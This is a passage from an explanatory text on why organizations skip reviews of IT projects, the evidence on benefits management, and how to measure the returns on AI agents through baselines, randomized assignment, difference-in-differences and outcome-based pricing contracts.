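Fear of blame fits the evidence better. Most people with the power to order a review have something to lose from it. The project's sponsor promised the benefits, the committee approved the project on that promise, and the IT department delivered the system. All three look bad if the review finds no benefits, while finding large ones earns the sponsor only some praise for a decision that everyone already assumed was right. Fear of blame would also explain why organizations held the kind of review that Kumar found, since checking whether a report is accurate threatens hardly anyone.

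Bringing in a newcomer doesn't always remove the bias. A new executive who inherits a system may want to find that it failed, especially if they have another one in mind. Some people are also reluctant to review a finished project only because they want to move on to the next one, according to CIO.

### Continuing with failing projects

A review can find serious problems and still change nothing. Researchers use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to keep putting money into a failing course of action. *Pulling the Plug* (Keil, 1995) describes a computer company that built a system to help its salespeople put together orders without technical errors. The salespeople made little use of it, but the company kept developing it for more than a decade. Managers knew about the low use but treated it as a reason to improve the system further.

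In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30% to 40% of projects showed some degree of escalation. Of the theories they tested, the completion effect, in which the pull to finish something grows stronger as the end approaches, best separated projects that escalated from those that did not. The estimate relies on auditors' judgments in hindsight, when it is easier to see which projects should have stopped.

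Continuing with a disappointing project can be the right decision. Suppose a company has spent $800,000 on a system and needs another $200,000 to finish it. The company should finish the system if it would then be worth $300,000, even though the total cost would be $1 million, and should stop if it would be worth only $150,000. The $800,000 is irrelevant in both cases, but the manager who spent it has a strong motive to believe that the finished system will be worth more than $200,000.

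A reviewer can distinguish escalation from ordinary persistence by checking whether managers changed their estimate of future benefits when bad news arrived. If the estimate stays at $300,000 after half of the intended users refuse the system, managers are probably using the estimate to justify the project.

### When skipping a review makes sense

Once an organization has spent the money, a review is worth its cost only if the result could change a decision. Some managers would use this argument to defend skipping reviews altogether, and it does justify skipping more of them than textbook guidance allows.

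The value of a review depends on what the company would do without one. For example, a company might run a system that costs $200,000 a year and think there is an 80% chance that it is worth $300,000 a year and a 20% chance that it is worth only $50,000. If the company keeps the system without checking, the average gain is $50,000 a year (0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $150,000). If a conclusive review lets the company cancel a bad system at once, the average gain rises to $80,000 a year. The review is worth the difference of $30,000 a year, or $90,000 over three years, so the company should be willing to pay $40,000 for it.

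With only a 5% chance that the system is bad, the same review would be worth $22,500 over three years, so the company should skip it. The company should also skip the review if a contract forces it to pay for the system for all three years and the result would affect nothing else. Hardly any company needs a study to decide whether to have payroll software.

A review can still affect decisions about other systems, though. A company locked into a three-year contract will still decide what to buy when it ends. A team that expects a review also has less reason to inflate an estimate of four hours saved to six. By the end of the project, that expectation has already influenced the forecast, so the company can save money by canceling the review. But if it always cancels, teams will stop expecting reviews and start exaggerating again. A company could instead review a random fifth of its projects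 for about a fifth of the cost, as long as no team knows in advance whether it will be chosen.

Many organizations rely on a general view of their IT instead of reviewing individual systems. In *Measuring Organizational IS Effectiveness*, Seddon, Graeser and Willcocks (2002) surveyed 80 senior IT managers in Europe and the United States, asking separately how each organization assessed its overall IT investments, individual projects and IT department. An overall assessment can miss a system that loses money. If nine systems each gain $50,000 a year and a tenth loses $300,000, the portfolio still gains $150,000. Canceling the tenth would triple that gain, but only a review of individual systems would identify which one to cancel.

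If organizations had skipped reviews after weighing the costs and benefits, they would have tended to review their largest and most doubtful projects. The British figures suggest that they often didn't, although a government can't easily undo a half-built railway. Weighing costs and benefits can therefore justify skipping particular reviews, but it doesn't explain well why most of them didn't happen.

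### What companies report about returns on AI

Companies that use AI have begun to face the same questions. In October 2026, The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* described measuring AI returns as often uncertain, confusing or incomplete, partly because returns take time to show up in a company's income. The article draws on a survey by Wharton Human-AI Research, a center at the University of Pennsylvania, and GBK Collective, a market research firm. Most of the leaders who responded thought their AI spending was paying off.

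The survey covered 1,416 leaders and employees at large American companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). Among the leaders, who ranged from managers to top executives, 80% reported a positive return on investment (ROI) and 28% a strongly positive one. These answers are consistent with The Information's headline, because a leader can believe AI pays off without being able to prove it. A positive return can also be small, such as $1.01 million back on $1 million spent.

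The leaders were in a similar position to the developers in Kumar's study, since many had probably chosen, approved or managed the AI they were judging. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) was the first edition to compare leaders' views with those of entry- and mid-level employees. It found that 73% of leaders said AI had significantly changed workflows, but only 58% of employees agreed. The gap was wider for training, which 78% of leaders but only 56% of employees considered adequate. Both groups may have answered honestly, since a director might be thinking of one team that has reorganized its work, while most employees know mainly about their own jobs. But if leaders overestimate how much work has changed, they may also overestimate the return.

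Wharton Human-AI Research and GBK Collective's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), the previous edition, used a 15-minute online questionnaire. Respondents could not work out a return on investment in that time, so their answers depend on what their companies had already measured. According to Business Wire, 72% of the leaders surveyed said they tracked measures of ROI such as productivity, profitability and throughput. Tracking is only the second step of a review, and someone still has to work out how much of any improvement came from AI.

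In the most prominent result of the 2026 survey, 35% of departments that measured AI by growth reported a strong return, compared with 13% of those that measured only efficiency. The researchers present measuring growth as a marker of success, and it may be one, since a company that looks only for cost savings will miss extra sales. But the difference may reflect where AI works best, because sales departments naturally measure growth while accounting departments measure efficiency. Departments with growing sales are also more likely to choose sales as their measure.

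Growth is also harder to attribute to AI. If a department's sales rise 12% in a market that grows 10%, AI can explain only a small part of the rise, but a manager who sees only the 12% may report a strong return. Invoice processing time depends much less on the market. Some of the gap between 35% and 13% could therefore come from worse measurement rather than better results.

Among companies with a single approved AI platform, 50% reported strong returns, compared with 9% of those still experimenting. Many of those still experimenting have probably had less time to benefit, so the comparison is weak evidence that choosing one platform raises returns.

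Companies that benefit from AI also seem unsure why. Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, reports on a Deloitte study in which some firms were finally seeing returns but lacked insight into what worked. A company that estimates its benefits without knowing what produced them has no lessons to apply to its next project.

### Whether agents are easier to review

Many companies now use AI agents that they could review. In the Wharton survey, 67% of leaders said their companies used agents to complete tasks or run workflows, though only 17% let them act autonomously. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at large organizations reported expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

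The lack of a promised benefit that a review can check may be a bigger problem with agents than with older software. In the same survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. A team that builds a tool in an afternoon may never need approval, so nobody writes a business case. Two years later, the company may depend on the tool but have no record of what it was for or how people did the work before.

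An agent may also have no final launch date. A reviewer can count 12 or 24 months from the day an ordinary system goes live, but a team can keep giving an agent new tasks, tools and instructions, so it can always say it is too early to judge. The company can avoid this by setting a calendar date for the review when it first pays for the agent.

The loss of knowledgeable staff should matter less with AI agents, because the people who keep an agent running know how it works and what it has done. But they also depend on it for part of their jobs, so they are no more independent than the developers who evaluated their own systems in 1990.

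### When the model changes between measurements

Changes to the underlying AI model can spoil a review just as they can spoil a pilot. For example, an agent that answers suppliers' questions about payments might resolve 60% of them without help from staff from January to June, then 80% after its vendor replaces the model in July. The company should use the 80% figure to decide whether to renew, but it needs both figures to check whether the business case was accurate. If the forecast was 75% from the start, the agent fell short for six months and then exceeded it.

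The new model may not have caused the whole increase. Perhaps staff also wrote better instructions in July, or the suppliers' questions became easier. To separate these causes, the company can run both models on the same old questions with the same instructions. If the old model resolves 62% of them and the new one 74%, the model probably accounts for about 12 of the 20 points and something else for the other eight. The company has to run this test before the vendor withdraws the old model.

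Lessons can also go out of date. A reviewer may find that an agent can't read handwritten invoices, and the next model may read them easily. A finding that clerks approve the agent's work without opening it is likely to stay true for longer, because a new model doesn't make clerks check more and may make them check less.

A manager whose agent gets a bad review can also reply that the result is for an old model and the next one will fix the problem. This is hard to reject because it is sometimes true. The company can test this claim by sorting the agent's failures by cause. If 70 out of 100 failures happened because the company's records lacked a customer number, a better model is unlikely to prevent most of them. If the agent had all the information but misread it, the manager has a better case for waiting.

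### Cheap logs and monthly bills

Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping a review of agents, because software can log every step they take. A reviewer can see which records an agent opened, what it wrote and how often it retried. But the log doesn't show whether the work was right, or how long staff would have taken to do it.

Someone still has to check the quality of the agent's work, though a sample is usually enough. If an agent handles 10,000 cases a month and an experienced employee spends ten minutes on each of 200 randomly chosen ones, the check takes about 33 hours and costs $1,500 at $45 an hour. If 80% of the sampled cases are acceptable, the share among all 10,000 is probably between about 74% and 86%. That is precise enough for many decisions, and the check is much cheaper than the reviews organizations used to avoid. Finding out what would have happened without the agent is still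 expensive, because it requires a comparison group.

Monthly billing also weakens the argument that the money is already spent. Suppose an agent costs $20,000 a month, the company can cancel at any time, and there is a 20% chance that it is worth only $5,000 a month. Each month without a review then costs the company $3,000 on average (0.2 × $15,000). A conclusive $6,000 review would pay for itself in two months.

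A company that is billed monthly can decide to stop using the agent in any month, but if it pays automatically, nobody makes that decision. Small payments can also make escalation easier. At $20,000 a month, the agent has cost $360,000 after 18 months, an amount for which many companies would require a business case. A manager who would hesitate to ask a committee for another $360,000 may easily let the agent run for another month, particularly if a new model is coming.

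PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that large firms are spending more on AI despite a payback period of five to six years. TechRadar's *Well it's about time*, on the McKinsey survey, reports that operating costs have constrained 20% of organizations, which still plan to invest more. Neither result is evidence of escalation by itself, because a good investment can be slow to pay off. Escalation would mean that these companies kept spending despite good evidence that their money was being wasted, and many of them may not have checked whether it was.

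A five-year payback period is also much too long to wait for a review, since the company will probably have changed models several times by then. It can check the forecast earlier by dividing it into yearly amounts. An agent that costs $1 million and is supposed to pay for itself in five years has to bring in an average of $200,000 a year. If it brings in $100,000 in total over the first two years, it needs $300,000 in each of the remaining three, six times its yearly average so far. A manager who still expects it to pay off on time should be able to explain why it will bring in so much more.

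## Whether managing for benefits works, and how to apply it to agents

Benefits management is the standard remedy for inflated business cases, idle software and missing reviews. Its advice to name owners, plan changes and check results is sensible, but the evidence that it works is much weaker than the evidence that organizations rarely follow it.

### How rare the practices are

Hesselmann (2019) reports in *Successful Benefits Realization in IS/IT Projects* that the share of organizations using benefits management rose from 12% in the first survey by Ward and colleagues to 25% in the second. Both figures are self-reported.

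In *Improving the Impact of IT Development Projects* (2008), Ashurst, Doherty and Peppard drew up a list of 26 practices from earlier research and searched for them in the records of 25 projects at a large IT consultancy. The practices covered planning the benefits, making the necessary changes in the organization, reviewing the results, and looking for further benefits once the system was in use. The researchers also emailed the 25 project managers, 15 of whom gave usable answers.

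No practice appeared in more than 15 projects. Three practices appeared in 10 to 15 projects: identifying the strategic reasons for the project, listing its expected benefits, and recording lessons at the end. Eight practices, including training staff with the benefits in mind, appeared in none. No project named benefit owners when it planned its benefits, and no project plan set aside time or money for changing the organization.

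Many of the listed benefits were too vague to check, such as making sales representatives "more effective". One of the few with a number was a target of a million website visitors a month, which measures usage. Most of the managers believed their projects had delivered value but admitted that nobody had collected evidence of it.

Ashurst and colleagues chose successful, well-documented projects, so the practices should have been easier to find there than in an average project. But the files came from the consultancy, and a client might have appointed a benefit owner without telling the consultants. The researchers acknowledge that consultants may regard benefits as the client's job.

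The study can't show whether projects need these practices, because hardly any of the 25 projects used them and hardly any measured their benefits. All 25 were technically successful, but not all of them delivered the benefits. For example, one delivered an online shop on time, on budget and to specification, but the client closed it within a year because it attracted too few customers.

### Three public organizations

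Four years later, the same researchers, Doherty, Ashurst and Peppard, looked for organizations that were trying to manage benefits. *Factors Affecting the Successful Realisation of Benefits from Systems Development Projects* is their study of a regional health authority, a university and a local council in Britain. They interviewed at least ten people at each, sat in on meetings and read project documents.

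Only the council succeeded. It planned changes in work alongside each system, involved customers and staff in the design, and kept reviewing the benefits for years after launch. Its new customer-management system raised the share of queries that staff resolved at first contact from 70% to 83%. The council also reported less sickness absence after it introduced a new personnel system.

At the health authority, staff tried to use a version of the benefits dependency network, but only after others had designed the systems. One interviewee described the exercise as a political game of looking for benefits that did not exist. The university listed general benefits without assigning them measures or owners. It canceled two of its four projects before launch, but its online learning system was widely used and mostly well liked.

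This contrast is less informative than it seems. The health authority went through a major reorganization at about the time its systems went live, and the units it had designed them for never used them. Even excellent benefits management might have failed in those conditions. The council had unusually committed leaders. Its chief executive was in daily contact with one project's leader, and a sponsor gave a project manager many hours of support each week for a year. These leaders might have succeeded with another method.

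The size of the council's gain is also uncertain. Doherty and colleagues report that first-contact resolution rose from 70% to 83% in one passage and, quoting the council's website, from 40% to 80% in another. The two versions may cover different periods or kinds of query, but the second gain is about three times the first. Neither figure has a comparison group. If similar councils improved by eight percentage points over the same years, the smaller gain would shrink from 13 points to five.

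All three researchers had helped develop the framework behind both studies, and Peppard also helped develop the Cranfield method. Their case studies show how a benefits plan can fail, for instance when it comes after the design is fixed, but they are weak evidence of how much a good plan adds.

### A survey of 456 people

Hesselmann noted that earlier studies kept recommending benefits management without testing whether it led to better results. The dissertation tests this with a survey of people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who had worked on projects with expected benefits. Of the 2,147 people invited, 456 completed it. About half of the respondents were project managers, and 62% described IT projects.

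Respondents rated statements about their project on a seven-point scale. Hesselmann then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each practice was linked to obtaining the benefits. Planning benefits and reviewing them were the most relevant practices. Teams that understood the business process and communicated well with the business side also tended to manage benefits better.

The main weakness is that the same person rated both the practices and the success. If two projects had identical planning, a manager whose project went well might remember the planning fondly and give it a six, while one whose project went badly might give it a three. The survey would then wrongly link better planning to success. The researchers also found respondents by searching professional networks for terms such as "benefits management", so many respondents probably already believed in it. Like the British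 researchers, Hesselmann was also developing a method, which appears later in the same dissertation.

Hesselmann had predicted that rewarding people for obtaining benefits would make reviews more effective, but the link between reviews and success was weaker where rewards were stronger. Perhaps people with a bonus at stake influence what a review finds, or they solve problems early, so reviews have less to correct. An organization can guard against the first possibility by having someone outside the owner's department calculate the result.

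A convincing test would randomly assign some projects to benefits management, but few organizations run enough comparable software projects to do this. If 25% of projects normally obtained their benefits and the method raised this to 40%, researchers would need about 300 projects, half in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Until someone runs such a trial, the main reason to use the full method is that it seems plausible. There is a stronger case for a baseline, an owner and a review date, because an organization needs them to find out what benefits it got, whether or not they increase those benefits.

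### Why people resist it

Benefits management is rare partly because fear of blame discourages reviews. Hesselmann points to another reason, which is that executives get better information about which projects deliver benefits, while project teams and the affected departments have to collect it. That information also makes the performance of those teams and departments easier to compare.

This account comes from 11 interviews. An IT consultant said people often complained about having to add another chapter to their project documents. A portfolio manager said employees in a culture of blame struggle even to estimate benefits. Nine of the 11 interviewees worked for software, IT services or consulting firms, so much of the evidence about what ordinary employees fear comes from people who advise or manage them. Hesselmann used the interviews to build a model of acceptance but did not test it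 with data.

The explanation does suggest that companies should collect as little new information as possible. Customer-service software already records most of what a company needs to evaluate an AI agent, so staff shouldn't have to fill in extra forms.

### What four companies told Fortune

Some companies that use agents heavily have developed parts of benefits management on their own. For *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, Lazzaro (2026) interviewed executives at four companies that ranked highly on a *Fortune* list for their use of agents.

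Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents. Its chief information officer, Kim Basile, said the count was not giving a true picture, so the company shifted its focus to whole business processes. Salesforce went from hundreds of agents to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. Andy White, who oversees the company's internal use of its own products, said it had "chased too much all at once".

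The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and depended on data that agents could handle well. It is now introducing agents in about ten areas, each with its own performance measures. In six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line, but customers would have owed that money anyway. The company reported significant cost savings but gave no figure.

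At Adobe, Toni Vanwinkle, who co-chairs the company's work on AI, wanted to know what the time saved led to, such as whether it helped win a client. Adobe has used agents to redesign a help desk for more than 30,000 employees, and it considered more than whether the agents closed requests faster.

These are the companies' own accounts, and none includes a comparison group. Adobe and Salesforce also sell agents. *Fortune* sought out companies that were far along in using agents, so companies that gave up are missing. The interviews are better evidence of what experienced users now choose to measure than of what they gained.

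### Choosing an outcome and an owner

A company with only one agent can test it more easily than researchers can test a management method, because the company can have thousands of cases to assign at random. A hypothetical retailer with 10,000 customer-service cases a month could randomly assign them to test an agent that answers customers and passes difficult cases to staff.

The retailer starts with an outcome it would want even without AI agents. It could use the cost per solved case, counting a case as solved if the customer got a correct answer and did not come back with the same problem within 14 days. It should also track a few things that could get worse, such as complaints and mistaken refunds.

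The benefit owner should be the head of customer service, because that manager decides how much overtime to approve and whether to replace people who leave.

A survey by Genpact, which helps companies run their operations with AI, suggests that many companies struggle to use the time AI saves. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports that 77% of 2,005 executives said their organizations had a defined approach to using freed time, yet 46% named difficulty in using it as a barrier to measurable value. Elena Christopher, the survey's lead author, said that freed time does not become freed capacity until someone is responsible for how it is used.

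The executives also reported that, on average, 49% of recent AI initiatives had delivered their expected value. Only 15% said their organizations had fully connected AI spending to profit and loss, so many of them were probably judging value without complete financial records. The article promotes a *Newsweek* webinar on the subject that Genpact also sponsored.

Next, the retailer records a baseline for at least three months before launch. For each type of case, the baseline should include the number of cases, the staff time they took, the share solved and the number of complaints. Random assignment will supply the main comparison, but the baseline can show whether the groups were alike at the start, and the retailer can fall back on it if the comparison fails.

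### Assigning customers at random

The retailer then assigns each customer at random to the agent or to staff. With thousands of customers, the two groups should have nearly the same mix of difficult questions, and any sale or delivery problem during the trial will affect both. The retailer should assign customers rather than individual cases, because otherwise someone who gets a poor answer from the agent may return and have the follow-up case counted in the staff group.

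Suppose each group has 5,000 cases in a month. In one group, staff handle all the cases and solve 75% of them. In the other, the agent completes 3,000 cases and solves 90% of those. It passes the remaining 2,000 to staff, who solve 60%. That group solves 3,900 cases in total, or 78%.

The agent's effect is therefore a gain of three percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The agent kept the easier cases, so comparing its 90% with the staff's 75% would overstate the gain at 15 points. The retailer has to count every case in the group it assigned the customer to, even if the customer immediately demanded a person.

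Costs need the same treatment. In this example, staff cost $45 an hour and spend 12 minutes on an average case, but 15 minutes on a case the agent passes to them.

| | Staff only | Agent first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Solved cases | 3,750 | 3,900 |
| Staff time on cases | $45,000 | $22,500 |
| Checking the agent's work | $0 | $4,500 |
| Agent fees | $0 | $5,000 |
| Supervision and maintenance | $0 | $4,000 |
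| Total | $45,000 | $36,000 |
| Cost per solved case | $12.00 | $9.23 |

The agent frees 400 hours of staff time, and the cost per solved case is $9.23 only if the retailer uses all of them. If it uses none, it still pays for those hours, and the cost rises to $13.85. To keep the cost from exceeding the staff-only $12, the retailer has to use at least 160 of the 400 hours. Only the head of customer service can report how many hours the retailer used, for example by showing how much overtime fell.

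### When the company can't assign customers at random

When an agent is built into a team's software so that either everyone on the team gets it or nobody does, the simplest evaluation is to compare results before and after launch. This means attributing every change since launch to the agent, which is most misleading when the company introduced it because of a crisis. If a team's cost per solved case is usually $12 but rose to $14 in a terrible quarter, it would probably have fallen back toward $12 without the agent.

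Difference-in-differences removes changes that affect everyone by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = (agent group after − agent group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

For example, the cost per solved case might change as follows:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teams with the agent | $12.40 | $10.10 | −$2.30 |
| Teams without it | $11.80 | $11.10 | −$0.70 |

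The estimated effect is −$2.30 − (−$0.70), or a saving of $1.60 per solved case. A before-and-after comparison would have put the saving at $2.30, and comparing the two groups only after launch would have put it at $1.00.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agent. The retailer can't prove this, but it can check whether the two groups' costs changed by similar amounts in the months before launch. The assumption is doubtful if the most enthusiastic managers volunteered for the agent, because their teams may already have been improving faster.

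With a staggered rollout, every team eventually gets the agent, but in a random order. Teams still waiting act as the comparison group. Staff often accept waiting more easily than never getting the tool, and the random order stops managers from choosing the strongest teams to go first.

A staggered rollout can give a wrong estimate of an agent's effect if the analyst compares new users with teams that already have the agent. Suppose an early team's costs are still falling by 20 cents a month as it learns, when a later team starts and immediately saves 50 cents. Using the early team as the comparison would give an effect of only 30 cents. The analyst should compare each new team only with teams that have not started, so no comparison is possible once the last team starts.

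### Spillover and staff who want the tool

Even random assignment can give the wrong answer if the agent affects the comparison group, a problem known as spillover. If the same employees serve both groups, the agent reduces their workload, so customers in the comparison group also get faster answers and the agent's benefit looks smaller than it is. The benefit looks larger than it is if staff rush the comparison cases to deal with difficult ones passed on by the agent.

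The retailer can reduce spillover by giving each group its own staff, or by assigning whole teams. But whole teams make the result much less precise, because cases handled by the same team tend to turn out alike. Statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of cases per team and r is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. With eight teams of 1,250 cases and an r of just 0.02, the answer is about 26. The 10,000 cases then carry as much information as roughly 385 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.7 percentage points to more than eight. The retailer would probably miss a three-point gain. Baseline data can recover some of the lost precision, but a company with only a few teams will usually learn more by assigning customers and separating the staff as well as it can.

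Withholding the agent is easier when customers use it, because no employee has to give anything up. If it drafts replies for employees, they may resent losing it or quietly use another AI tool. Similarly, developers in METR's later trial left out of the trial tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

The retailer could instead let everyone use the drafting tool but offer extra training to a randomly chosen half. If 80% of the employees offered training use the tool, compared with 50% of the others, and their group averages 0.6 minutes less per case, the estimated effect of using the tool is 0.6 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5), or two minutes saved per case. This estimate applies only to people who used the tool because of the training. It also assumes the training didn't make anyone faster in any other way, so it should cover how to use the tool, not how to answer customers.

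### Setting a date and a threshold

Before launch, the retailer writes down when it will decide and what result would make it stop. It might choose a date six months after its first payment, and keep the agent only if the cost per solved case is at least 10% below the staff-only cost and the share of solved cases is no lower. In the example, the cost could be at most $10.80, so the retailer would need to use at least 264 of the 400 freed hours.

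The threshold also has to account for the setup cost. At exactly $10.80, the agent group would cost $2,880 a month less than the staff group. Extending the agent to all customers might save about $5,760 a month, so a setup cost of $60,000 would take more than ten months to recover. If the retailer expects to replace the agent sooner, it should set a stricter threshold.

Managers should check the results before the deadline to catch harmful mistakes, and should stop the trial at once if the agent starts giving refunds to the wrong people. Declaring success early is riskier. A standard statistical test has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, but if the retailer runs it at ten evenly spaced points during the trial and stops at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 19%.

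When the vendor changes the model, the retailer needs to repeat the measurement. Rerunning old cases is a quick first check, but it can't show how customers will react to the new answers. To measure that, the retailer can permanently send a random 5% of customers to staff instead of the agent. That gives it about 500 comparison cases a month, enough to estimate the difference in the share of solved cases between the agent and staff to within about four points in a month or two points in a quarter.

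With a permanent comparison group, the retailer gives up the agent's benefit on 5% of its cases. The few employees who still handle ordinary questions may also become unusually good at them or lose practice, so after a few years they may no longer resemble the department that the agent replaced.

### Paying for each resolved case

Some vendors offer to charge for each case an agent resolves instead of each one it attempts. This outcome-based pricing moves some of the risk of failure to the vendor, but the customer still needs measurement, because someone has to decide what "resolved" means.

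Suppose the retailer extends the agent to all 10,000 monthly cases, and it again completes 60% of them. Under the contract, the vendor charges $1.20 per resolution and counts a case as resolved if the customer never asks for a person. The vendor bills for 6,000 cases, or $7,200. By the retailer's definition, the agent solved only 5,400 of them, so each solved case cost $1.33 in fees.

The higher price matters much less than what the contract rewards. The vendor earns nothing extra for improving the agent to solve the other 600 cases, because it has already billed for them. If it hides the button for reaching a person and 500 more customers give up, it earns another $600. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund and the customer believes it, the case counts as a success.

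Under a stricter contract, the retailer might pay $1.33 for each case that meets its own definition. The bill would still be about $7,200, but the vendor would now earn about $800 more by solving the remaining 600 cases. It would earn nothing by hiding the button unless those customers got an answer that worked. A stricter definition can therefore be worth having even if the vendor raises its price to compensate.

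Vendors can reasonably object to strict definitions of a resolution. A customer may come back because the warehouse sent the wrong shoes again, which isn't the agent's fault, and the retailer saves money whenever it disputes a resolution. The two sides could agree on exclusions in advance and have an independent reviewer check a random sample of cases each month. They could then adjust the bill by the share of sampled cases that failed.

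Even an accurate count of resolutions doesn't measure the agent's benefit. If the agent is so easy to reach that customers ask it things they used to look up on the website, the number of cases might rise from 10,000 to 12,000. The vendor would charge for resolving the extra cases, although many of those customers would have found the answer themselves. The cost per solved case might fall, because the extra questions are easy. The retailer can detect this by also comparing total service cost per customer in the two randomly assigned groups, including customers who never made contact.
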